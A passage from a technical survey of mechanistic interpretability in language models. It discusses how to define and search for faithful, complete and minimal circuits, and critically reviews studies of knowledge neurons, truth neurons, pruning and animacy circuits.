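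$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

(The main text of the paper misprints the last formula, but one of its captions has it right.)

In the OR network, the circuit $\{h_1\}$ is faithful but not complete. With $K = \{h_1\}$, the damaged circuit is empty and outputs 0, while the damaged model still has $h_2$ and outputs 1. The circuit $\{h_1, h_2\}$ meets all three criteria, because removing either neuron changes the output once the other is silenced. This minimality criterion therefore lets a circuit keep redundant neurons. A minimal sufficient circuit, from which no neuron can be removed without losing the behaviour, keeps only one of the two. No circuit for the OR network can be both complete and minimal in this stricter sense, so a researcher has to decide which kind to look for.

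For the name task in GPT-2 small, the circuit's gap from the full model was 0.46 out of 3.56. Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler circuit without the backup heads or the two heads that push against the right answer. Its gap was only 0.1, so it was more faithful. But it did worse on completeness when they silenced random sets or whole classes of heads, because the full model had backup heads that the simpler circuit lacked.

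A full completeness check would require testing over 67 million subsets, even if we counted each of the 26 heads only once, so Wang and colleagues tested only some of them. Random subsets and whole classes of heads produced only small gaps for their main circuit. A greedy search for the worst subset then found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The main circuit therefore fails the completeness test, and a few random subsets would not have revealed the failure. Every head met a low threshold for minimality, an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference for some choice of $K$.

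### Four degrees of minimality

Even the stricter idea of minimality comes in several strengths. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four, using a network whose output combines six components by exclusive or, written $\oplus$, which gives 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they match. From two binary inputs, the components compute

$$v_1 = x_2, \quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad v_6 = x_2 \oplus x_2 = 0$$

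Equal terms cancel in pairs, so the full network outputs $x_2$. A circuit is sufficient here if it outputs $x_2$ for all four inputs.

| Sufficient circuit | Strength of minimality | What can still go |
|---|---|---|
| All six | Quasi-minimal: at least one component can't go | $v_6$ can go, though $v_1$ can't |
| $v_1, v_2, v_3$ | Locally minimal: no single component can go | $v_2$ and $v_3$ can go together |
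| $v_2, v_4$ | Subset-minimal: no group of components can go | Nothing, but a smaller circuit exists elsewhere |
| $v_1$ | Cardinally minimal: the smallest circuit overall | Nothing |

The problem in the second row can also occur in language models. Suppose three neurons add 4, 2 and −2 to a metric, for a total of 4, and the circuit must stay within 10% of that total. Dropping any one neuron changes the total to 0, 2 or 6, all out of range. But the first neuron alone gives exactly 4, because the other two cancel. Someone who tests one neuron at a time would report all three as a minimal circuit. Yavuz first made this mistake, then changed the definition to require that no smaller subset passes.

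The problem doesn't arise if the sufficiency test is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a sufficient circuit never makes it insufficient. In that case, if a circuit fails without neuron $i$, every subset of the remaining neurons fails too. So if removing each neuron on its own makes the circuit fail, removing any group of them does as well. Ordinary tests aren't guaranteed to be monotonic, because models contain components that make the right answer less likely.

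Hadad and colleagues prove that a more demanding test is monotonic. The circuit must match the model under any activations that the components outside it could take over a whole region of inputs. They assume that any mixture of these activations stays within the range under test. Adding a component to the circuit then gives that component a value the test had already covered, so a circuit that passed will still pass.

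Another version of the test covers every small change to an input image. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, circuits that passed on sampled images averaged 12.6 neurons, but only 19% of these circuits stayed within tolerance across all small changes. Circuits built to stay within tolerance across all such changes averaged 15.8 neurons. Finding one took about ten minutes instead of a third of a second, and the software that certifies these circuits can't yet handle large language models.

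### Searching for a small circuit

The easiest search keeps the top $k$ neurons in the attribution ranking, silences the rest, and increases $k$ until the behaviour returns. A binary search avoids testing every $k$. If the top 5,000 of 10,000 neurons produce the behaviour, the next test keeps 2,500; if those fail, the one after keeps 3,750, and so on. About 14 tests lead to a $k$ for which the top $k$ neurons pass and the top $k - 1$ fail. The circuit is then quasi-minimal, because it needs the last neuron on the list, but any neuron ranked above that one may be unnecessary. Such lists were long in Dhawan's fly model, with a median of 320 connections.

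Greedy removal starts with the whole network or a long shortlist and shrinks it one neuron at a time, as in the capital-city example. One pass can miss neurons that become removable later, so a thorough version repeats the pass until it can remove nothing more. The result can depend on the order of removal. On the OR network, trying $h_1$ first leaves $\{h_2\}$, and trying $h_2$ first leaves $\{h_1\}$. On the exclusive-or network, every order removes $v_6$ and then stops at five components, although $v_1$ alone would be enough.

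Greedy addition works in the other direction, starting with every neuron silenced and restoring those that improve the metric. This fails on the AND network because restoring either $h_1$ or $h_2$ alone leaves the output at 0, so the search ends with an empty circuit.

Exhaustive enumeration tests every subset and is sure to find the smallest circuit, but each extra neuron doubles the work.

| Search over $n$ neurons | Sufficiency tests | Guarantee |
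|---|---|---|
| Growing a ranked list, by halving | About $\log_2 n$ | Quasi-minimal |
| Greedy removal, one pass | $n$ | Subset-minimal if the test is monotonic |
| Greedy removal, repeated passes | Up to about $n^2$ | Locally minimal |
| Greedy addition, one pass | Up to $n$ | None: it may miss neurons that only work together |
| Exhaustive enumeration | $2^n$ | Smallest overall |

Hadad and colleagues describe a shortcut for finding the smallest sufficient circuit when the test is monotonic. It involves finding blocking sets, which are groups of neurons whose silencing breaks the behaviour. Every sufficient circuit must contain at least one neuron from every blocking set, and the smallest set of neurons that meets this condition is the smallest sufficient circuit.

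For example, suppose the output needs $h_1$ together with either $h_2$ or $h_3$. The minimal blocking sets are $\{h_1\}$ and $\{h_2, h_3\}$, so the smallest sufficient circuits are $\{h_1, h_2\}$ and $\{h_1, h_3\}$. The algorithm silences single neurons, then pairs, then triples. After each round, it calculates the smallest set that contains at least one neuron from every blocking set found so far. If that set passes the sufficiency test, it is the smallest circuit. Otherwise, its size is a lower bound on the size of the smallest circuit. On small image networks, some circuits found by greedy removal matched this bound, so no smaller circuit existed. With 10,000 neurons, however, there are about 50 million pairs and 170 billion triples, so this method needs a shortlist of neurons too.

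### Using attribution to guide the search

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WASD*, combine attribution with greedy addition and removal. They ask which neurons are enough to hold a model's next token in place while the prompt changes around them. Their method has five steps:

1. Make variants of the prompt by deleting or replacing words.
2. Run Circuit Tracer, an attribution tool from Anthropic, on each variant, and record each neuron's activation and its contribution to the output token.
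3. Rank the neurons by average contribution.
4. Go down the ranking, fixing each neuron at a multiple of its highest recorded activation. Keep it fixed only if the model then gives the original token on more of the variants, and stop once it does so on 90% of them.
5. Release the fixed neurons one at a time, and drop any that the 90% doesn't depend on.

On Gemma 2 2B, the final sets for classifying the sentiment of film reviews averaged 1.5 neurons and preserved the output on 92% of variants. Those for completing factual sentences averaged 2.8 neurons and preserved it on 93%. Fixing the ten neurons with the highest attributions preserved the output on only 31% of variants for film reviews and 50% for factual sentences, although Yu and colleagues tuned the multiplier for those neurons as well. For film reviews, fixing only the top three did better, at 46%. Attribution was useful for deciding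 which neurons to try first, but taking the top of the list gave larger sets that worked less well. The search's high figures are partly a result of its 90% target.

Yu and colleagues test a different kind of sufficiency. They leave all the other neurons running and fix the chosen ones at 6.5 times their highest recorded activation. This shows that a few neurons can force an output, which is useful for controlling a model. For example, neurons taken from Chinese prompts made the model complete 89% of English prompts in Chinese. The test doesn't show that the same neurons could produce the behaviour alone at their normal strength. The neurons also belong to a replacement model, in which Circuit Tracer substitutes more interpretable parts for some of the original ones.

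Yu and colleagues say the search is guaranteed to reach the threshold because the candidates cover all the input tokens. But step 4 discards any neuron that doesn't help immediately, so it could discard two neurons that work only as a pair. They acknowledge that the result may be only a local optimum.

### Why the smallest circuit is hard to find

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, ask whether a faster algorithm could avoid the exponential running time. Given a network made only of MLP layers, a single input and a size limit $u$, the algorithm must find a circuit of at most $u$ neurons that gives the same output as the full network on that input, or report that none exists.

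They prove that this problem is NP-hard. Checking a proposed circuit takes one forward pass, but no algorithm can find one in polynomial time for every network unless P = NP, which would make thousands of other hard problems solvable in polynomial time too. The problem remains hard for shallow networks. Many of the circuit problems they study are also hard to approximate, including when we accept a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or an algorithm that is right only with high probability.

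These results concern the worst case. Adolfi and colleagues defend that choice by arguing that we know too little about trained networks to assume they are easier. The theorems rule out a fast method that works on every network, but a simple search may still find circuits quickly in a particular language model. The theorems also don't apply to weaker goals, such as finding a quasi-minimal circuit. Researchers generally can't prove that no smaller circuit exists elsewhere in the network.

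### AND-like and OR-like parts

The searches also differ in the kind of structure they find. Removal tests start from an ordinary run and corrupt one component at a time. Restoration tests start from a run on a corrupted prompt and restore one component at a time. Chen, Zhu and colleagues, in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, explain the difference with three kinds of gate. In addition to AND and OR, they use an ADDER, whose inputs contribute separately. With two inputs and an ADDER that averages them, the outputs are:

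| Gate | Remove one input from an intact gate | Restore one input to a silenced gate |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| OR | 1 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| ADDER | 1 → 0.5 | 0 → 0.5 |

Removing either input to an AND gate stops its output, so removal reveals each input's role. When both inputs are missing, restoring only one does nothing. An OR gate still works after losing one input, so removing a single input reveals nothing, but restoring either input brings the output back. An ADDER responds to both tests. Greedy removal does slightly better than single removals on an OR gate, because it keeps whichever input it tests last.

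Chen and colleagues derive two smallest circuits from this. A circuit that reproduces the behaviour on its own needs every input to the AND and ADDER gates but only one input to each OR gate. A circuit whose removal breaks the behaviour needs every input to the OR and ADDER gates but only one input to each AND gate. They call breaking the behaviour on removal completeness, although it is closer to what this field usually calls necessity than to Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion.

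They then ran both kinds of test on GPT-2 small and labelled each connection AND if only removal found it, OR if only restoration found it, and ADDER if both did. To check the labels, they compared removing one input of a gate with removing two. For AND gates, removing the second input added little damage. For OR gates, removing the first input did little damage, and for ADDER gates, removing two did much more damage than removing one. In the name-task circuit, OR gates almost always joined heads that do the same job, and AND gates usually joined heads with different jobs.

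Circuits found by combining both tests were about as faithful as circuits of the same size found by removal alone, but did more damage when taken out of the model. They also varied less across random seeds, as we would expect if using removal alone leaves an arbitrary input from each OR gate in the circuit.

The sorting depends on both tests returning about the same number of connections. If removal returns many more, for example, some ADDER connections will look like AND connections. Chen and colleagues add that their method can't identify exclusive-or gates. Both tests can also miss neurons in nested gates. In the network that needs $h_1$ together with either $h_2$ or $h_3$, removing $h_2$ or $h_3$ alone changes nothing, and neither does restoring it alone, because $h_1$ is still silenced.

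### Six published circuits under test

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested how good six published circuits are. Programmers had built two of them into small transformers by hand, so the correct circuit was known. The other four came from trained models and perform one task each: continuing repeated sequences, choosing the right name, choosing a later year, and completing the documentation of Python functions.

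Each circuit faced three strict tests:

- *Equivalence.* On a random example, the circuit should be about as likely to beat the full model as to lose to it. Shi and colleagues allowed a tolerance of 0.1.
- *Independence.* After the circuit's removal, the remaining model's score on an example should say nothing about the full model's score on it. Any relationship means that some of the relevant information survived.
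- *Minimality.* Removing an edge from the circuit should change its score more than removing an irrelevant edge would. To find out what an irrelevant edge does, they added random paths to the circuit and removed edges from those.

The two hand-built circuits gave the expected results. The circuit for repeated sequences passed two of the three tests, and the documentation circuit passed the minimality test. For two of the trained models' circuits, removing 20% of the edges barely changed how well they approximated the model, so the published versions included many edges that contributed little. Shi and colleagues also designed easier tests that compare a circuit with random ones, and concluded that the published circuits were far from random.

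A pass on the strict tests is weaker evidence than a failure. A circuit passes each test unless the data give strong enough evidence that it lacks the ideal property, so passing is easier with a small sample. The equivalence test also doesn't measure how far the circuit's scores are from the full model's, so a circuit that scores far too high on half the examples and far too low on the other half would pass.

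### Are minimal sets unique?

The OR network has two minimal sufficient sets, which share no neurons. The exclusive-or network has five: $v_1$ alone, and the four pairs that combine $v_2$ or $v_3$ with $v_4$ or $v_5$. A search that returns one of these sets has found only one of the network's minimal sufficient circuits. Adolfi and colleagues reserve the term "necessary circuit" for the neurons that all minimal sufficient circuits share. The AND network has two such neurons and the OR network has none.

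Demonstrations on large models rarely address whether a circuit is minimal. Yavuz describes one from Cammarata's essay for Goodfire, in which Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", the villain. Removing a group of 18 neurons, taken from an attribution graph, makes it answer "Simba", the hero, and lowers the probability of "Scar" to 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers instead gives a probability of 0.91. The group clearly matters, but the essay doesn't report how its size was chosen or what its subsets do. A smaller subset, perhaps of only four neurons, might have been enough, and there might be more than one such subset.

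Yavuz studied these possibilities in three smaller models, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, using questions that take two steps to answer. For example, to answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", a model has to get from the film to Simba (the bridge), and then from Simba to Scar. The metric was the logit of the final answer minus the logit of the bridge. Excluding questions that a model got wrong or was too unsure about left 11 for Qwen, 11 for Llama and 10 for Gemma.

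For each chain, Yavuz ran the first-step question ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?") and copied neuron activations from that run into the run on the two-step question. Yavuz chose 12 neurons for each chain by their measured and estimated effects, as in the capital-question experiment. Copying all 12 made the model prefer the bridge in 10 of 11, 10 of 11 and 8 of 10 chains. Copying 12 random neurons never did. Each group also worked on rephrased versions of its own question but had little effect on other chains.

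Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all.

| Model | Smallest sets that flip the answer, by chain | Chains with disjoint flipping sets |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1, 2, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 4, 5, 8 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 7 | 7 of 8 |

Flipping the answer never required the full group of neurons. For the Lion King question, four neurons were enough in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. In 17 of the 28 chains, two sets with no neurons in common could each flip the answer.

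That doesn't have to mean the model has two separate mechanisms. The neurons' effects roughly added up, so different subsets could be enough to flip the answer. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the metric by 0.6. If the metric starts at 3.2, any six neurons flip the answer, so the group can be divided into two halves that both work. If it starts at 5.0, a flip takes nine neurons, and any two sets of nine overlap. Yavuz's results fit this explanation. Disjoint sets existed in 13 of the 15 chains where the metric started below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 where it started higher. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the data, so these exact counts deserve little weight.

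The sets are also not sufficient circuits. All the other neurons kept running, so the experiment shows which neurons are enough to change an answer but not whether they could produce it alone. Part of the effect was general disruption, since copying activations from a different two-step question also lowered the metric a good deal. Each set is minimal only within the 12 candidates.

Yavuz cites two earlier results specifically about sufficient circuits. One study enumerated every candidate circuit in small networks trained on toy tasks and found several that reproduced the same behaviour. Work on large language models found faithful circuits with different structures for the same task, including a very sparse one in which no single edge was indispensable.

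Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025), in *K-MSHC*, try to build redundancy into the definition. They look for the smallest set of attention heads for which silencing the whole set and then restoring any $K$ of its members brings back a chosen share of performance. Any set of $K$ heads meets this condition as written, because restoring all $K$ gives back the full model. Their results therefore depend on the search procedure rather than on the definition.

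### Checking every subset of a circuit

Most circuits are far too large to test exhaustively, as Yavuz did with 12 neurons. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) addresses this by changing the model. The method ranks the connections between attention heads and MLPs with a version of EAP-IG and cuts the weakest. It then trains a small add-on to the weights until the model's outputs through the remaining connections match the original model's. If accuracy on the task or general language ability drops too far, it undoes the cut and tries a smaller one.

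In 30 of the 32 combinations of four tasks and eight models, the resulting circuits were smaller than the ones EAP-IG found in the unmodified models, by a factor of 8.1 on average. Running the same search without changing the weights gave larger circuits in 29 of the 32, so most of the reduction came from retraining. Making the cuts in random order instead of ranked order typically gave circuits 50 times larger.

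Nineteen of the circuits had at most 13 edges, few enough to test every subset. Eleven of these were subset-minimal, meaning that no smaller subset of their edges worked. Of the other eight, seven had one to three unnecessary edges, and the eighth kept 12 edges when three were enough. Greedy removal guided by attribution therefore often, but not always, reached a subset-minimal circuit. Testing the subsets of one circuit can't rule out a smaller circuit made of different edges.

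Testing edges one at a time would have been misleading for the larger circuits. Senthil Kumar counted an edge as individually necessary if removing it lowered accuracy by at least five percentage points. In circuits of up to eight edges, typically every edge was individually necessary, but across circuits of all sizes, the median share of such edges was between 2.5% and 15%, depending on the task. Yet removing a whole circuit reduced accuracy on the name task from 99% to 52% (chance is 50%), while removing the same number of random edges left it at 98%. Single-edge tests miss much of a circuit's effect because edges interact. In all 48 runs where Senthil Kumar tested removing edges in pairs, at least one pair had a joint effect that differed from the sum of its separate effects.

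When Senthil Kumar replaced each head that fed the output in the small circuits with another from the same layer, 30 of 32 circuits did no better than chance. The choice of heads was therefore probably not arbitrary, though a different combination from other layers could also work.

Strictly, these circuits describe the retrained models. The retrained models seem to stay close to the originals, giving the same answer on a median of 96.5% of test examples, and EAP-IG had already ranked most of the circuits' edges highly before retraining. In GPT-2 small, the condensed circuit for the name task had 24 heads, 17 of them among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified. It included all three of the main heads that copy the name but omitted three of the eight backup heads, which a sufficient circuit can leave out.

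## What the pipeline has found in language models

Published studies of language models often stop at the second stage and don't test for sufficiency, so the strength of their evidence depends heavily on their controls.

### Neurons for single facts

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), Dai, Dong and colleagues looked for the neurons behind individual facts in BERT, an early Google model that fills in missing words. Their metric was the probability BERT gave to the right word in a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is ___".

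BERT-base has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, or 36,864 neurons at the blank. To score a neuron, Dai and colleagues raised its activation from 0 to its actual value in 20 steps and added up the gradients. Their formula moves one neuron at a time, which would take 6.6 million passes for nine prompts. They report 13.3 seconds per fact, so their program must have moved many neurons together, as with IG-activations.

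A neuron can score highly because of a prompt's wording rather than the fact it asks about. To filter out such neurons, Dai and colleagues compared different phrasings of each fact:

1. They wrote several prompts for the fact, using about nine templates per relation (a relation is a type of fact, such as "capital of").
2. On each prompt, they kept the neurons that scored more than a fifth of the highest score.
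3. They then kept only neurons that passed on more than 70% of the prompts, and moved this cut-off up or down until each relation averaged two to five neurons per fact.

The pipeline found an average of 4.13 neurons per fact in BERT. Its third step is designed to produce a small number, so this isn't a discovery about BERT. The overlap between facts is more informative. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, while two facts with different relations shared only 0.09.

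Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. For comparison, Dai and colleagues picked neurons by activation instead of IG score and applied the same filter. Zeroing those neurons lowered the probability by only 1.5%, and doubling them lowered it by 1.3%.

The neurons' usual activation levels strengthen this comparison. In Yavuz's capital-question experiment, zeroing did damage by removing a constant level that the network relied on. Here, the knowledge neurons' usual level was already close to zero, with an average activation of about 0.49 on web text about their fact and −0.02 on random prompts. The neurons picked by activation averaged over 2.2 on every kind of text, so zeroing them was a much bigger change, but it did far less damage.

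Dai and colleagues also ran a partial test of specificity. For each of four relations, they permanently silenced the 20 neurons that appeared most often across its facts. Silencing the place-of-birth neurons raised perplexity by 107% on place-of-birth facts and by 1% on other relations. The effect was weakest for citizenship, where the increases were 37% and 4%.

"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" used random neurons as a control only when it tried to rewrite facts. It changed the vector that each chosen neuron adds to the residual stream, subtracting the old answer's embedding and adding eight times the new answer's. The new answer became BERT's top prediction for 34.4% of facts, compared with none when random neurons were edited. But a random neuron may be almost inactive on the prompt, so editing its vector would barely change what it adds to the stream. Random neurons that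 were active on the prompt would have been a fairer control.

### The same search finds grammar

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, argued that these results don't show that the neurons store knowledge. They ran the same search on grammar, using 1,000 pairs of sentences like "Carl cures those horses", in which BERT has to choose "those" over "that". One neuron in layer 10 had high scores for both "this" and "that", and another in layer 9 did for both "these" and "those". The search finds neurons for the plural as well as for facts like the capital of Ireland, so a short list of high-scoring neurons is not evidence of a special store for facts.

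They also questioned the metric, because silencing the neurons shifted probabilities but had only a limited effect on which word the model chose. For example, if the right answer has a probability of 0.60 and the runner-up has 0.20, a 29% fall takes the right answer to 0.43. BERT will probably still give the same answer, in which case the behaviour hasn't failed by the definition of necessity used so far.

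Niu and colleagues argue that something counts as knowledge only if it carries over to equivalent statements. A model edited to give Rome as Canada's capital should also name Canada as the country whose capital is Rome. A model that links dentists with toothache should also link them with tooth pain. ROME, a more elaborate editing method that changes MLP weights, failed both kinds of test. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLPs store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

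The silencing experiments still show that the probability of "Dublin" depends on a handful of neurons, but not that those neurons contain the fact. Redundancy may help explain why the top answer so often survives silencing. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024) found that different knowledge neurons can store the same fact. *Knowledge Localization* argues that the idea of a fact stored in a few neurons is too rigid and ignores attention's role in expressing the fact.

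### Truth neurons

In *Truth Neurons*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) applied the first two stages to truthfulness, which is much broader than a single fact. They gave six chat models questions from TruthfulQA, a set of 790 designed to attract common false answers. Each question came with one true and one false option, labelled A and B in random order. They scored neurons in the MLPs and attention layers by taking the IG score for the right letter minus the IG score for the wrong one.

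The researchers used only questions that the model answered correctly, and split them in half to avoid choosing and testing neurons on the same data. They used one half to select neurons that stood out on at least 40% of the questions, and the other to test whether each neuron's average score difference was reliably above zero. They then set the selected neurons to zero and measured accuracy, using the same number of random neurons as a control.

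| Model | Neurons silenced | Intact accuracy | Random neurons silenced | Truth neurons silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 35 | 65.7% | 65.9% | 58.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 114 | 55.6% | 55.5% | 49.9% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 655 | 50.8% | 51.4% | 49.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37 | 62.2% | 62.1% | 43.3% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 181 | 58.1% | 58.5% | 50.0% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 75 | 61.9% | 61.9% | 49.4% |

In Llama 3.1 8B, silencing 37 neurons that the pipeline identified lowered accuracy by 19 percentage points, while silencing 37 random neurons barely changed it. The result for OLMo 2 7B means little, because the intact model scored 50.8% and guessing would give 50%. Li and colleagues report its drop of 1.4 points as statistically significant, but their ten test runs reused the same questions with the options reordered, so the significance test gives little evidence about whether the result would hold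 on new questions.

The choice of threshold may also have inflated the effects. Li and colleagues set it by hand for each model, based partly on what silencing the neurons did. They had noticed that a high threshold left too few neurons to affect performance and a low one damaged the model's ability to follow instructions. The accuracy test also seems to cover the whole dataset, including the half used to select the neurons.

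To test whether the neurons matter beyond TruthfulQA, Li and colleagues silenced them while the models answered two other question sets. Accuracy fell in 11 of 12 cases, by widely varying amounts. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, OLMo 2 7B fell from 50.8% to 28.1%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, while Qwen2.5 3B improved slightly. They report no comparison with randomly chosen neurons for these tests.

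In all three question sets, the model must pick the right option from a list. Neurons that help with that format would pass every test in the study, even if they had nothing to do with truth. A multiple-choice task about something else, such as which option contains more letters, would help distinguish these neurons from ones that are involved in truth. Llama 3.1 8B's score of 43.3% is another reason for such a control. A model that had only lost the ability to tell true from false should score about 50%, so silencing the neurons either pushed the model towards false answers or sometimes stopped it from answering with a letter at all.

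### High scorers that lower accuracy

Ali, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models*, silenced high-scoring neurons to try to improve the model. They suspected that some of these neurons drive confident answers through shortcuts, such as associating a keyword with a particular option.

They scored MLP neurons on ten example questions, using the model's highest logit as the metric, regardless of which answer it represented. They then silenced the top 5%, 10% and so on, up to 40%, of neurons in one layer at a time, and kept the combination of layer and percentage that gave the best accuracy on the examples. In Llama 3.1 8B, 5% of a layer is 717 neurons. The scoring needs no labels, but choosing the layer and percentage does, because measuring accuracy requires the right answers. They nonetheless describe the method as working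 without labels.

On separate test questions, accuracy rose by 0.6 to 10.3 percentage points across all 18 combinations of three models and six tasks. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 75.2% to 82.4%.

Random pruning of the same models changed accuracy by at most 0.04 points, and often left it identical to two decimal places. Removing hundreds of neurons would normally change at least a few answers, so this is surprisingly little if random pruning removed that many. Ali and colleagues don't say whether they searched for the best layer and percentage for the random sets, as they did for the high scorers. If they didn't, some of the high scorers' advantage over the random sets could come from the search.

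Still, the gains on new questions show that a high score doesn't mean a neuron is useful. IG measures how much a neuron contributes to the metric, which here is the logit of the model's top answer. Suppose the right answer is A, with a logit of 10, but the model answers B, with a logit of 11. A neuron that adds 2 to B's logit and nothing to A's scores +2. Silencing it lowers B's logit to 9, so the model now answers correctly. If the metric were the right answer's logit minus the wrong one's, the same neuron would score −2.

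A better metric solves only part of the problem, because a neuron that favours B helps whenever B is correct. Ali and colleagues found that silencing high-scoring neurons improved accuracy in some layers and reduced it in others. They couldn't tell from the scores alone which effect it would have in a given layer, so they had to measure accuracy.

The improvement doesn't prove that the neurons encoded shortcuts, either. If a model answers "yes" too often, silencing neurons that make "yes" more likely would raise its accuracy on yes-or-no questions even if those neurons had nothing to do with keywords or other misleading patterns.

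### Twenty connections for animacy

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, carried out more of the pipeline's steps, though they worked with connections between attention heads and MLP blocks rather than with neurons. They studied how models tell from a sentence whether the next noun should be a person or a thing. For example, "The victim was examined by the" calls for a person, such as a doctor, while "The victim was blinded by the" suits a thing, such as an explosion.

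The metric was the average logit of more than 400 nouns for people minus the average logit of more than 400 nouns for things. Using so many nouns prevents a single word from dominating the result. GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B got both sentences right in 45% to 50% of pairs. Punzo and colleagues studied only those pairs, so the circuits describe only how the models succeed.

They ranked the connections with EAP-IG on 500 pairs and evaluated the results on about 4,000 others. To test sufficiency, they started from the sentence that calls for a thing and copied in the circuit's signals from the sentence that calls for a person. A circuit passed if this restored at least 85% of the difference in the metric. Qwen3 4B needed 1.7% of its connections, and the other models needed 7% to 13%. Random sets of the same size restored almost nothing.

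The necessity test replaced the signals on the 20 highest-ranked connections with those from the contrasting sentence and measured how much of the difference was left.

| Model | Top 20 replaced | Most damaging set of 20 from ranks 21–200 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.014 | 0.712 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.031 | 0.741 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.056 | 0.696 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.015 | 0.583 |

Replacing the top 20 connections removed almost the whole effect in every model, and replacing matched random sets removed far less. The table gives a more demanding comparison, with other highly ranked connections. Punzo and colleagues tested 100 random selections and nine consecutive blocks of 20 from ranks 21 to 200, and none did nearly as much damage as the top 20.

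These 20 connections are necessary but not sufficient, like a single neuron in the AND network. One of the highest-scoring connections runs from the input to the first MLP block, which contributes little directly to the final choice but seems to prepare information about the verb for later layers. Cutting off that information at the start would ruin many tasks that depend on verbs, so the 20 connections may be essential without being specific to animacy. Punzo and colleagues didn't test them on unrelated tasks.

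To look for backup circuits, the researchers removed the top 20 connections and reran the whole search on the rest of the network. The best circuit restored between 1.6% and 5.6% of the difference. After they removed the full 85% circuit, the best one restored less than 0.05%.

This search adds less than it seems to. If a strong backup had taken over when the top 20 connections failed, it would already have reduced the damage in the necessity test. The replacement signals may also have kept a backup inactive, because they carry information about the wrong verb rather than no information. Punzo and colleagues acknowledge that their search doesn't rule out every kind of redundancy.

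The circuits didn't always work on related tasks. When Punzo and colleagues used different sentences and asked for named entities instead of common nouns, the full models were right 84% to 94% of the time, but the original circuits were right 5% in GPT-2 small, 17% in Llama, 47% in Gemma and 52% in Qwen. A circuit can be sufficient and necessary on one dataset and still miss much of what the model uses for the same distinction on other data.

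### Whether the same parts recur

Li and Subramani measured the specificity of circuits and their consistency, meaning how much the same parts recur across different prompts for a task. They tested five models: Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each with its chat version, and Qwen3 4B. The six tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, the name task, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the easy and hard parts of ARC, a school science test.

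For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they took the top-scoring 10% of parts as that prompt's circuit, $C_i$. The task's circuit, $S$, contains every part that appears in at least half of these. Consistency is the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit:

$$\mathrm{Reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

If a prompt's circuit has 100 parts and 80 of them are in the task's circuit, reuse for that prompt is 80%. Li and Subramani calculated reuse with EAP-IG and with relevance patching (RelP), first on components (attention heads and whole MLP blocks) and then on single neurons. They measured necessity and specificity on 200 held-out prompts per task.

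| Circuits | Median reuse | Mean necessity | Mean specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

The component circuits were consistent but hardly specific, while the neuron circuits were specific but hardly consistent. Replacing activations with averages instead of zeros gave the same pattern.

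Part of the consistency of component circuits comes from their size. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, including 26 MLP blocks. EAP-IG selected 24 components per prompt, nearly all of them MLP blocks. Any two sets of 24 blocks out of 26 must share at least 22, so high reuse was almost unavoidable. High reuse also doesn't indicate that a model is good at a task. When Li and Subramani followed OLMo 2 1B through training, reuse was highest very early, when accuracy on most of the tasks was still near chance.

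The top 10% of neurons is over 20,000 per prompt. Many of these presumably have small scores whose order is mostly noise, which would lower reuse. But this can't fully explain the low reuse, because neurons were still far less consistent than components when Li and Subramani kept only the top 1%.

The name task shows that a circuit containing only the parts that prompts share can miss the parts that do the task. Silencing the task's neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani found the same with autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B, where silencing the 256 shared features left accuracy at 100%. Silencing each prompt's own top-scoring features instead made the right name at least 160,000 times less probable. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name differ from prompt to prompt, which is why averaging over prompts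 removed them.

### Needed for every task

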